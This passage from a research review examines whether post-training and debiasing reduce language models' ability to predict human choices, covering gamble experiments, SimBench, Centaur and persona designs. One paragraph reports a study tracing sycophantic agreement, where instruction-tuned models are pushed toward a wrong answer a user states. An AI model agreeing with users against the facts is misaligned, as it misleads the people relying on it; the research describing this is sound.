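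*SimBench* adds a third way of scoring that helps to reconcile the two. It covers 20 datasets, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and risky choices, and compares a model's predicted distribution of answers with the real one. The distance between them is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences over all the options. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the model did no better than giving every option the same probability. If people split 70 to 30 and a model predicts 80 to 20, the distance is 0.1. An even split would be 0.2 away, so the model scores 100 × (1 − 0.1/0.2), or 50. (The benchmark divides by an average over each dataset instead, so that evenly split questions don't cause a division by zero.)

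Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed. Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gives the same answer. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and instruction tuning lowered the score once normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread, passed about 0.8. With two options, this value corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24.

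A statistical analysis of the same data separated two effects of instruction tuning. One raised the score by 6.5 points, probably because the models followed the task better, and the other lowered it by 1.7 points because their answers had become less varied. Overall, the larger instruction-tuned models scored higher than their base versions, with Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rising from 13.3 to 27.6. So whether post-training helps or harms may depend on how much people disagree in the experiment, and much of the harm comes from predictions that are too uniform.

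That comparison measured the two kinds of model differently. The researchers read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters, but asked the instruction-tuned models to state percentages because this gave them substantially better scores than the letter probabilities did. Both of the other studies used token probabilities throughout, which may have put post-trained models at a disadvantage.

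### From post-training to debiasing

Post-training changes many things at once, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about debiasing than they may seem. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes up to three stages for the Olmo 3 models: supervised fine-tuning, then training on some 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts with no KL penalty. Any of these stages could make a model worse at predicting people, and so could learning a chat format or a polite tone.

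Comparing the model before and after each stage would narrow down the cause but not isolate it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that each stage starts from the model produced by the previous one, so its effect may depend on what came before. That study therefore trains models along five paths, with stages left out or reordered. Nobody has done the same for predicting human choices.

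Ordinary post-training also doesn't reliably remove biases. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how strongly individual attention heads push a model toward a wrong answer that someone has stated in the prompt. The ten strongest of the heads that carry a stated opinion had an average effect of 0.116 in the instruction-tuned model, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The parts that retrieve the model's own answer had hardly changed. If a model like this also fits human data worse, the removal of bias can't be the reason, because the model has become more susceptible to what others say.

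Training for correct reasoning is the part of post-training most like debiasing. Binz and colleagues found a slightly larger loss for reasoning models than for instruction-tuned ones (0.14 against 0.11), but such a small difference between two averages is weak evidence. Debiasing could do less harm than full post-training because it uses fewer examples and often trains only a small LoRA addition. It could also do more harm to the predictions that matter here, because its examples target human errors directly. The averages cover hundreds of experiments, most of them unrelated to anchoring, framing or majorities, so a loss confined to those three would barely change them.

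The results also leave out the most widely used chatbots. The developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not release the base versions, so outsiders cannot measure how post-training has changed these models' ability to predict human behaviour. Among the open models, Shapira and colleagues found that the base models' advantage grew with size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation rose from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion weights to 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more. If the trend continues, the largest models have lost the most predictive ability. But their post-training differs from that of the open models and may include material that teaches them about human behaviour.

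Training can also improve a model's fit to people. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on human choices, predicted human behavior better than its base model did in experiments it had not seen, with an average *d* of 0.28. The effect of training on fit therefore depends on what the model is trained to do.

### Does the knowledge survive?

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-trained models retain knowledge of how people behave, and that post-training has changed only which behaviour they express. They reason that erasing this knowledge would have made the models worse everywhere, but the models improved on one-shot games and lotteries. This fits the tilt formula, in which training reweights the base model's answers. Such a reweighting can in principle be reversed if no answer's probability has fallen to zero.

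The argument rules out general forgetting, but a model could also forget selectively. It could lose information about retaliation and bluffing while learning to read lottery problems more carefully, and the results would look the same. Researchers can show that the information survives only by eliciting it. Asking the model to predict a human failed to do this, by 105 to 3. Further training also failed to restore the predictions of ordinary text that Li and colleagues tested.

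Other results suggest that instruction-tuned models retain at least some knowledge of how people answer. In *SimBench*, they predicted the spread of people's answers better when they stated percentages than when the prediction was read from the probabilities of their immediate answers, so those probabilities understate this knowledge. In Psych-201, instruction-tuned models fitted the human data better when the transcript was plain text than when it was in the chat format they were trained on. The weights were the same, so part of the loss must come from how the model responds to the format. Even with plain text, though, the instruction-tuned models fitted the data less well than their base versions.

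The most direct way to separate what a model knows from what it expresses is to examine its internal activations. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) did this for a different judgement, whether a German text was written by a person or by an AI. In six base models and their post-trained versions, probes of the activations distinguished the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers did not, and post-training made them worse on average. Post-training had the opposite effect on another task, judging whether statements containing a negation are true. Every model's activations encoded whether the statements were true, but several base models failed to use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected this.

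Laubrock also found that adding just 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the model's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgements of chat messages, so that it tended to mistake human messages for AI ones. If knowledge about human choices responds to training in the same way, a few thousand examples might be enough to recover it after debiasing, but they would have to cover the situations where the model will be used. Whether it does is unknown, because authorship and truth are properties of a text the model is given, while a person's next choice has to be inferred. A probe trained to predict the choices in Psych-201, first in a base model and then in its post-trained version, would show whether the information is still there.

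## Prediction and role-play tests: whether models can describe biased people on request

When researchers asked post-trained models to predict people's decisions in games, the models had to answer immediately. A chatbot can normally reason first, and its user can describe the person it should predict or imitate. In several studies that tested models under these easier conditions, the people the models described were often too rational, and sometimes too uniformly biased.

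### Choices between gambles

Liu and colleagues tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. The human data came from choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50 percent chance of $10. At least 15 people answered each problem. The team asked the models three questions about 9,831 of the problems: what a participant would choose, what share of participants would choose each gamble, and what "you" would choose.

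They compared the answers with people's choices and with a simple rule, which is to take the gamble with the higher expected value (the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability). These are the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before predicting a participant's choice:

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the expected-value rule | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
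| With people's choices | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

People's own choices correlated with the rule at only 0.48. Judging from the published error figures, most people took the gamble with the higher expected value in about 74 percent of the problems, while GPT-4o predicted that they would in about 97 percent. The other two prompts gave similar results. When GPT-4o chose for itself as a participant, its choices correlated with the rule at 0.90. When the team asked it to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

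Reasoning also made the answers all-or-nothing. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people rose from 0.60 without reasoning to 0.64 with it, but its mean squared error (the average squared gap between the predicted and actual shares) got worse, from 0.137 to 0.160. If 60 percent of people choose a gamble, a model that always names that gamble is predicting 100 percent. The published figures imply that the human shares had a standard deviation of about 0.22, so predicting an even split for every problem would have given an error of about 0.05, less than a third of GPT-4 Turbo's with reasoning. The prompt that asked for shares let the models express a split, but their answers still stayed close to the expected-value rule, so overconfidence was not the only problem.

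These results and the finding that post-trained models usually predict people's lottery choices better than their base versions can both be true. The earlier finding compared post-trained models with base models, whereas Liu and colleagues measured how far post-trained models were from people and tested no base models. Training that moves a noisy predictor toward the expected-value rule can bring its predictions closer to people's choices than the base model's were, yet still leave it predicting more rational choices than people make.

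### What people expect of one another

Liu and colleagues also ran the task in reverse, asking models to infer what someone wants from what they choose. They used an experiment from Jern and co-authors (2017), in which people saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. Someone who takes that sweet instead of two others probably likes it more than someone who takes it instead of one. Another version used electric shocks, which reverses the inference, because accepting one shock to avoid two others doesn't suggest a special preference for it.

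The standard for comparison was an observer who assumes that people mostly choose what they value. If *U*ⱼ is the total value of the items in option *j*, this observer expects the person to choose it with probability

exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*U*ₖ),

where the sum runs over all the options, and then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the choice to the values. In the version with sweets, people's rankings correlated with this observer's at 0.98. GPT-4o's correlated with the observer's at 0.95 and with people's at 0.97. With shocks, people's rankings fitted the observer a little less well (0.90), and GPT-4o's were again closer to people's (0.87) than to the observer's (0.68).

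GPT-4o interpreted other people's choices much as people do, although it predicted those choices poorly. Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that people also overrate one another's rationality. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they really are.

A model that matches these expectations will seem realistic even when it is wrong. Suppose an anchor sways 60 percent of car buyers, but most people would guess 30 percent. A human rater who sees both figures will probably prefer 30 percent, and training on such ratings would teach the model to give that answer. Only a comparison with recorded choices would expose the error. Liu and colleagues propose making it one goal to match people's expectations and another to match their behaviour, with a separate model for each.

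However, the sweets task doesn't show the models making a mistake. It involves no risk, misleading wording or arbitrary numbers, so we can reasonably assume that people chose what they liked. That assumption would be wrong for the anchored car buyer. Liu and colleagues also had no human predictions for the gambles, so their study can't show whether people would have predicted the choices better than the models did.

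### Biased choices in conversation

In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, each of the 1,648 people in the final sample talked to a chatbot and then faced one of six problems. Three tested framing: a disease problem like Tversky and Kahneman's, a restaurant whose distance was given in miles or minutes, and a choice between car and public transport with or without an environmental message. The other three tested status quo bias by describing one option as the current arrangement in decisions about a safety budget, an inherited investment and a job offer.

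Before the problem, some participants answered easy yes-or-no questions. Others compared performers described relative to one another and had to remember the details, a task they rated as much more demanding. The models received each participant's demographic details and conversation, then answered the problem as that person. One prompt said only that the model was a participant in a research study. Another asked it to respond as naturally as in everyday life. A third told it to be highly susceptible to framing, status quo bias and anchoring.

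The table gives the size of each bias as Cohen's *h*, which measures the gap between two percentages. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The maximum is about 3.14, when everyone makes a choice under one condition and no one does under the other. Each cell shows the effect after the easy conversation and then after the demanding one:

| Problem | People | GPT-4.1, minimal prompt | GPT-4.1, biases named |
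|---|---|---|---|
| Disease (framing) | 0.21 → 0.73 | 1.77 → 2.45 | 0.69 → 0.81 |
| Restaurant (framing) | 0.29 → 0.14 | 0.65 → 0.24 | 1.17 → 0.93 |
| Transport (framing) | 0.23 → 0.57 | 2.22 → 1.98 | 0.35 → 0.74 |
| Budget (status quo) | 0.78 → 0.79 | 1.50 → 0.89 | 2.78 → 2.78 |
| Investment (status quo) | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.15 → 0.01 | 2.77 → 2.76 |
| Job (status quo) | 0.46 → 0.58 | 2.78 → 2.77 | 2.19 → 2.63 |

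With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.1 matched people on whether a bias was statistically significant in 9 of the 12 comparisons. When the prompt named the biases, it matched in 7. The paper concludes that explicit instructions make a model exaggerate, but the whole drop comes from the investment problem, where people reportedly had no bias.

That null result is doubtful. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) analyses the same status quo data separately and lists the choices. After the easy conversation, 74 percent of people who had inherited the moderate-risk investment kept it, while 22 percent of those who had inherited the high-risk investment switched to the moderate-risk one. That would be a large status quo effect, with an *h* of about 1.1, but the reported value is 0.09. Either the table is mislabelled or the effect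 size is miscalculated. When the investment problem is excluded, GPT-4.1 matches people in 7 of 10 comparisons with either prompt.

Naming the biases in the prompt made some effects larger and others smaller. It brought the disease and transport effects much closer to the human ones but more than tripled the budget effect after the demanding conversation. With either prompt, many effects were several times the human size.

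Part of the excess arises because the researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time. Suppose 60 percent of people choose the certain option after one wording and 40 percent after the other, an *h* of 0.40. The best guess for each person is then the certain option after the first wording and the risky option after the second. A model that always guesses this way is correct for 60 percent of people, the highest accuracy possible without knowing more about them, but its answers have an *h* of 3.14, which greatly overstates the effect of the wording on the group. Asking for percentages, or sampling answers in proportion to their probability, would avoid the problem.

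The models seem to have learned little about the individuals. GPT-4.1 predicted 72 percent of the choices in the budget problem correctly, but guessing an even split for everybody would have been right 73 percent of the time. When Pilli and Nallur replaced participants' replies with random text, the predictions became only slightly less accurate. They conclude that the models captured what people tend to do, but not what a particular person was likely to do.

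The effect of mental load is a harder test. In people, the demanding conversation clearly increased the bias in the disease and transport problems. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.1 reproduced the increase only in the disease problem. When the prompt named the biases, it did so only in the transport problem. Across all six problems, GPT-4.1's changes correlated with people's at 0.60 with the minimal prompt and 0.77 with the prompt that named the biases. GPT-5's correlation was −0.77 with the minimal prompt, the opposite of the human pattern. With only six problems, none of these correlations is statistically significant.

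GPT-5 was also worse at showing a bias where people did. With the minimal prompt, it matched them in 4 of the 12 comparisons. Naming the biases in the prompt raised this to 8 but lowered GPT-4.1's score.

### Guessing how others will play

In the number-guessing game, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is one half and the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is about 25. If the others have worked this out too, the best choice is about 12.5. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the textbook solution, but real players usually stop after a step or two.

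Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, recreated 16 versions of this game from earlier experiments, with 50 answers from each of five models. The prompt described the opponents and told the model that it had the same skills and knowledge as they did. These are the average guesses in four of the 18-player games:

| | Half the average, students | Two-thirds, students | Two-thirds, first-year economics students | Two-thirds, game theory conference |
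|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.1 | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Winning number | 13.5 | 24.5 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

The models' guesses were lower than people's in nearly every case. HSE University's announcement, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, explains that models often lose because they overestimate how logically their opponents will play.

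The figures support only part of this. The human average is the right standard for imitation, and the models imitated ordinary players badly. But a model that predicts its opponents correctly should pick the winning number, which is well below their average. The winning numbers in the table are the human averages multiplied by the set fraction. By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4 was almost exactly right in the half-the-average game. GPT-4o guessed too high there, as if the students were less sophisticated than they were, and four of the five models did the same with the first-year economics students. Only Llama 4 Maverick consistently guessed far too low. The prompt also mixed imitation with prediction, because the model had to play to win but with its opponents' abilities.

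Results from Llama models of different sizes show that a match with people can be misleading. In the half-the-average game, the average guess fell from 49 for the smallest model to 28 for the 70-billion-weight model and 21 for the 405-billion-weight model. The 70-billion model came within about a point of the students' average, but it guessed 33 against the conference audience, whose average was 19. It may have matched the students only because it was partway between guessing near the middle of the range and playing the textbook solution.

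### Playing a beginner

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 121 board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe. More than 450 people judged the games before playing them. Some estimated how likely the first player was to win, and how likely a draw was, if both sides played reasonably. The models answered the same questions, and the researchers could also estimate the outcome under best play for 78 of the games.

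Agreement with best play, measured by *R*² (the share of variation explained), rose from 0.50 for o1 to 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5, compared with 0.62 for people. Agreement with people's judgments rose up to o3 but fell with GPT-5. Because people can partly work out who has the advantage, better reasoning helps a model match their judgments up to a point, but further gains toward best play move its judgments away from theirs.

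Collins and colleagues report that it was hard to make GPT-5 judge games as a novice would. When the prompt's wording changed from "reasonable" to "optimal" play, o3's answers moved close to best play, but GPT-5's agreement with best play hardly improved, because it had already treated reasonable play as nearly perfect. This shows GPT-5's default behavior. No prompt explicitly told it to imitate a beginner, and it might have done better with that instruction. The human figures are people's expectations of how a game would go, not results of beginners' games, so on this task GPT-5 was moving away even from what people expect of one another.

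*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) did make the role explicit, telling two newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.7 Flash, to answer a reading test as fifth graders. Real pupils' scores varied widely, but both models scored almost perfectly, and the scores of the more capable 3.7 Flash clustered more tightly near the top. Like the curse-of-knowledge experiments, this test concerns what a model knows rather than how it judges.

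Ge and colleagues found that newer models' own choices follow expected value closely. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99 percent of the time when it was worth more than the sure option and 3 percent of the time when it was worth less. If GPT-5.2 predicted that people choose the same way, its predictions would be even less accurate than those of the 2024 models. Asking it to predict the choices in choices13k would show whether it makes this mistake.

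More capable models don't reliably simulate people better in other areas either. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 Nano simulated people's security behaviour better than the full GPT-4.1, and that longer reasoning didn't help GPT-5. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared models with people in a simulated race to develop AI. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to an opponent's last move about as strongly as people did, but the models' strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's.

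### Knowledge or recitation?

A model that shows a bias on request may just be repeating descriptions of that bias from its training data. Psychologists have discussed the disease problem since 1981, and a prompt that mentions framing strongly hints at the expected answer. Pilli and Nallur raise this possibility about their own results. It would also explain why gpt-oss-120B conformed so heavily once the prompt mentioned Asch. A more general tendency to exaggerate in role-play may also contribute, since *PersonaArena* (2026) found that strong models such as GPT-5.1 often exaggerate one salient trait of a character.

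Recall is still useful, since an adviser who has only read about framing can warn a patient about it. But when a situation differs from the textbook examples, the effect may be weak or depend on the circumstances, and a model that knows only the effect's usual direction will predict it wrongly.

The board games of Collins and colleagues help control for memorised answers, since few of them can have appeared in training data. Alekseenko and colleagues disguised the number game as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot, and most of the models played much as before. Their play therefore did not depend on the familiar wording, but a model could still recognise the game by its structure.

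Another result from that study does suggest that the models were following a memorised routine. With two players, the lower number always wins, so choosing 0 can never lose. The models never gave this argument in their 500 answers to the two-player versions. In most of their answers across the whole study, they instead worked through some of the familiar steps down from 50.

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) also changes the structure, using the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play. The puzzle is famous, so a modest bid from a model proves little. Checking whether the bids change sensibly when the rules change is more informative.

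Effect sizes are harder for models to reproduce from memory than directions. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) had ten models stand in for participants in published studies. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the effects that went the right way, 54 percent were less than half or more than twice the human size, excluding cases where the human effect was close to zero. Even on a textbook framing problem, where people's preference reversed with the wording, the models often favoured the certain option under both wordings.

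A model may also have memorised published effect sizes. Researchers could test for this with a check from *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026). They would give the model a paper's reference and main claim without the data, ask it for the effect size, and flag the study if the answer is within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure. Some matches will be lucky guesses, and a model may have absorbed a result it can't state on request, so the check works best alongside new experiments.

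Interactions and null results are probably the strongest controls. Textbooks report that framing sways people, but seldom how much more it sways them after a tiring conversation about musicians. Problems in which people ignore a cue would identify a model that shows the bias whenever it recognises the type of question. The investment problem could have been such a test if its human result were clear.

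*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures a language model's knowledge of people by how much human data an algorithm trained only on the task would need to predict as well as the model does. If a model predicted as well as an algorithm trained on 500 human responses before debiasing, but only as well as one trained on 50 afterwards, it would have lost most of its useful knowledge for that task.

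These controls are especially important in debiasing experiments. A debiased model might lose the ability to predict how a new leaflet would sway a patient but still recall the published result of the disease problem, so a test built on famous problems would not detect the loss.

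## Training on human choices, and designs that could keep both abilities

If ordinary post-training makes a model worse at predicting people, training it on records of human choices should improve its predictions. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

### Centaur

The training data, Psych-101, is the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, again as transcripts of whole sessions. Binz and colleagues froze the weights of Llama 3.1 70B and trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter, which added about 105 million weights, or 0.15 percent. Only the tokens that recorded a person's response counted toward the training loss, so the model learned to predict choices, not the wording of instructions. One pass through the data took about five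 days on a single graphics processor.

Centaur was trained on data from 90 percent of the participants and tested on the rest. The average negative log-likelihood of the test participants' responses was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised models from cognitive science. These averages correspond to assigning probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 percent to the response the person gave. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that the comparison disadvantages the specialised models, because psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately.

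Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that were not in its training data (lower scores are better):

| Experiment | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step choice task | The story, with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | The structure, with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | The whole domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

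Binz and colleagues later measured a gain of *d* = 0.28 on new tasks in Psych-201, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.48 (standard error 0.10).

Centaur shows that further training need not harm a model's fit to people, but it doesn't show that one model can have both abilities. Its scores on general machine-learning benchmarks held steady, but its own behaviour became more like people's on CogBench, which measures ten aspects of a model's behaviour. This is to be expected, because the transcripts call the participant "you", so training doesn't separate what the model would choose from what a person would choose. If asked to value a car, Centaur might well give a typical participant's valuation, anchoring included. The data also come mostly from learning and decision-making experiments. Binz and colleagues still planned to add social psychology, among other areas, so Centaur's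 success is little evidence of how well it predicts people's reactions to a majority.

### Does Centaur use the right information?

Several critics suspect that Centaur relies on patterns in the sequence of responses and makes little use of the task itself. Xie and Zhu made this argument in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. When they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J", Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they left only the list of keys the person had pressed, it still did better on two.

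Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. Its failure to follow the instruction to answer "J" is weak evidence for this, because the person in the rest of the transcript often presses another key. A good predictor should infer that this person is ignoring the instruction. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original prompts than with any of the altered ones, so it uses some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

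The result still matters for anyone building an adviser, because a chatbot rarely has a list of its user's last 50 choices, and a predictor that depends on such lists could do much worse in a conversation than in the tests. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that four tasks do not refute the approach but do shift the burden of proof. Centaur's developers did not respond to Live Science's questions about the criticism.

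In an independent study, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 models with between 135 million and 14 billion weights on Psych-101. They then replaced the content of the stimuli and feedback with placeholders but kept the person's choices. This removed 75.7 percent of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, so the models were not relying on past choices alone. Some of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar placeholders themselves, which could confuse a model. The models were also smaller than Centaur, though trained in much the same way.

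### Predicting the next choice and playing a whole session

Namazova and colleagues point out that a model can predict people's choices well but still fail to simulate them. In the tests above, the model sees a real person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, whereas a simulated participant has to continue from its own. Suppose someone picks option A 50 times and then option B 50 times. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly, but if it starts with A and continues from its own choices, it never switches to B.

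Centaur was tested on a task in which one option paid off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, until the two swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the choices in the test data better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. A standard learning model, not people, generated the test data, so this test shows a gap between predicting choices and simulating them more than a departure from human behaviour.

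A second task did use human data, but the two teams disagree about the result. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play it alone and reported that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often it picked the better option and found that the number of choices left had no such effect. Their check is more demanding, because different strategies can earn similar totals.

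Other criticisms concern Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behavior successfully is not the same as explaining it, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also objects to treating successful predictions as a sign of human-like thought. An adviser can do without an explanation if the predictions are right. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticizes Centaur as a model of cognition but suggests it could be useful in areas such as medicine and disaster response.

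The complaint that Centaur lacks basic human limits matters more in practice. Critics cited by Science (2025) noted that it recalls too many digits and responds at superhuman speed. A predictor without a human memory limit could overestimate how much of a long leaflet a patient will remember.

### Five ways to have both abilities

Training on human choices is one ingredient of a system that judges well and also predicts people. Developers could combine the two abilities in at least five ways, and in each of them an important part is still only a proposal:

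| Design | Evidence so far | Proposal only |
|---|---|---|
| A separate predictor that the assistant consults | Base models and Centaur predict people well in many experiments | Connecting one to a debiased assistant |
| A switchable adapter | Centaur is a LoRA addition to a frozen model | Switching between it and a debiasing adapter |
| Debiasing examples mixed with predictions about people | Both kinds of training work separately | Combining them |
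| Personas based on measured traits | Three models in one bargaining game | Using them with a debiased model |
| A mathematical model of human error | Simulated people in a maze | Predicting how cues sway real people |

**A separate predictor.** Debiasing the assistant cannot damage a predictor that has its own weights. The predictor can also be small, at least for familiar tasks. By raising the LoRA rank to 32, Oh and Gobet got a model with only 0.6 billion weights to match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants. New experiments were much harder. On 18 experiments from Psych-201, only 3 of their 14 trained models did better than a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 base model with no such training. An adviser constantly meets new situations, so it would need a large predictor, and running two models would take more compute.

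The assistant also has to consult the predictor when it is needed. If debiasing has led the assistant to predict that people ignore random numbers, it may fail to do so. When it does consult the predictor, it has to format the situation as suitable input, which is difficult with base models because small changes of format can stop them from producing a usable answer.

A **switchable adapter** needs only one large model, because developers can remove or swap a LoRA adapter without changing the model's frozen weights. They could train one adapter to debias the model and another to predict people, then load whichever one a question requires. The adapters would take little storage, since Centaur's is less than 1/600 the size of its model.

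However, many questions need both adapters. To advise a seller on an opening price, the system would first have to predict the buyer's reaction with one adapter and then weigh the options with the other. A mistake in switching could be serious, because advice from the human-choice adapter would contain human errors.

**Mixed training data.** Developers could instead keep a single set of weights and add examples about people to the debiasing data. For the car in the opening example, the model would learn to answer 3,600 marks whichever number the generator printed, and also to predict that buyers would say 3,300 after the low number and 3,900 after the high one. If the debiasing then affected its predictions about people, the training loss would rise. Each question has to make clear whether it asks for the model's own answer or a prediction of someone else's. Transcripts in the style of Psych-101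 use "you", so they could teach the assistant the errors that the other examples remove.

The human data would be the main expense, though the number of participants may matter less than the variety of experiments. Oh and Gobet trained models on fractions of Psych-101 that kept all 160 experiments. Their figures imply that a sixteenth of the data, about 670,000 choices, gave their largest model two-thirds of the improvement from the full set. Adding more participants to the same experiments helped less and less. Laubrock's results on AI-written text also suggest that coverage matters.

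**Personas from measured traits.** A prompt can describe a particular kind of person without changing the model's weights. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) tried this in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*. They used a survey of 1,000 Americans that had measured 21 traits, such as altruism, patience and risk aversion, in tasks with real money. Each of 1,000 simulated players received one real person's results.

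The players took part in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a share of 100 coins, and the responder either accepts it or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. People often reject low offers, but without personas the models accepted almost anything above 20 coins. Kitadai and colleagues compared the simulated and human results by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The distances, multiplied by 100, were:

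| Model | Proposer, no persona | Proposer, best persona | Responder, no persona | Responder, best persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.25 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Personas made the responders behave much more like people but helped the proposers less. Kitadai and colleagues point out that a responder only has to react to an offer, whereas a proposer has to anticipate someone else's reaction. Gemini's responders matched people best with only six traits, so more detail did not always help. The survey and the human results came from different people, so the study cannot show whether a persona predicts the behavior of the person it describes. In Psych-201, descriptions of participants barely improved predictions about individuals.

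The 21 traits do not include how easily a model is swayed by anchors or majorities, so developers would have to measure that separately. Personas also depend on the model's ability to play a role, and debiasing might weaken that ability.

**A mathematical model of human error.** The last design stores knowledge of people's errors in equations, where training the assistant cannot change it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a person who acts sensibly on a faulty memory. A number θ sets how fast the person's memories decay. The person works out by Bayes' rule what the remaining memories imply about the world, which gives a possibly mistaken belief *b*, and then takes action *a* with a probability proportional to

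exp(τ*Q*(*b*, *a*)),

where *Q* is the value the person expects from the action and τ sets how reliably they choose the best one. An assistant that watches the person's actions can estimate both θ and what the person currently believes. It does so by keeping many guesses and giving more weight to those that made the observed actions likely.

In simulations, an agent had to look at an object in one room of a maze, remember it, and walk to the matching exit. The method recovered the agent's rate of forgetting in fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could then decide whether a reminder was enough or directions were needed. The simulations had no human participants, and the assistant was given the layout of the maze and the way memories decay, which may be different in real people.

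The same approach could be applied to anchoring. A simple model says that a buyer's estimate is

(1 − λ)*v* + λ*A*,

where *v* is the value the buyer would give without an anchor, *A* is the anchor and λ is the anchoring index. The invented buyers who said 3,300 marks after 2,800 and 3,900 after 5,000 have a λ of 600/2,200, or 0.27, and a *v* of about 3,490. The model predicts that they would say about 3,630 after an anchor of 4,000. This kind of formula supplies the assumption about human error that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary, and anyone can inspect it. But it also predicts an estimate of about 275,000 marks after an anchor of a million, which is absurd. Each bias would need its own formula, along with limits on where it applies.

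### An experiment that would decide the matter

Whether developers need separate weights depends on how much debiasing changes a model's predictions about people. The debiasing studies discussed so far measured only the models' own answers. To measure the predictions too, researchers could write a few hundred new problems that no model can have memorised, each with and without a misleading cue. They could then randomly assign people to one version.

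Researchers would give the model every problem in three forms. They would ask for its own answer, ask what most people would answer, with a percentage for each option, and ask it to answer as a particular participant. They would then debias the model's own answers, using examples that never mention other people, and ask all the questions again.

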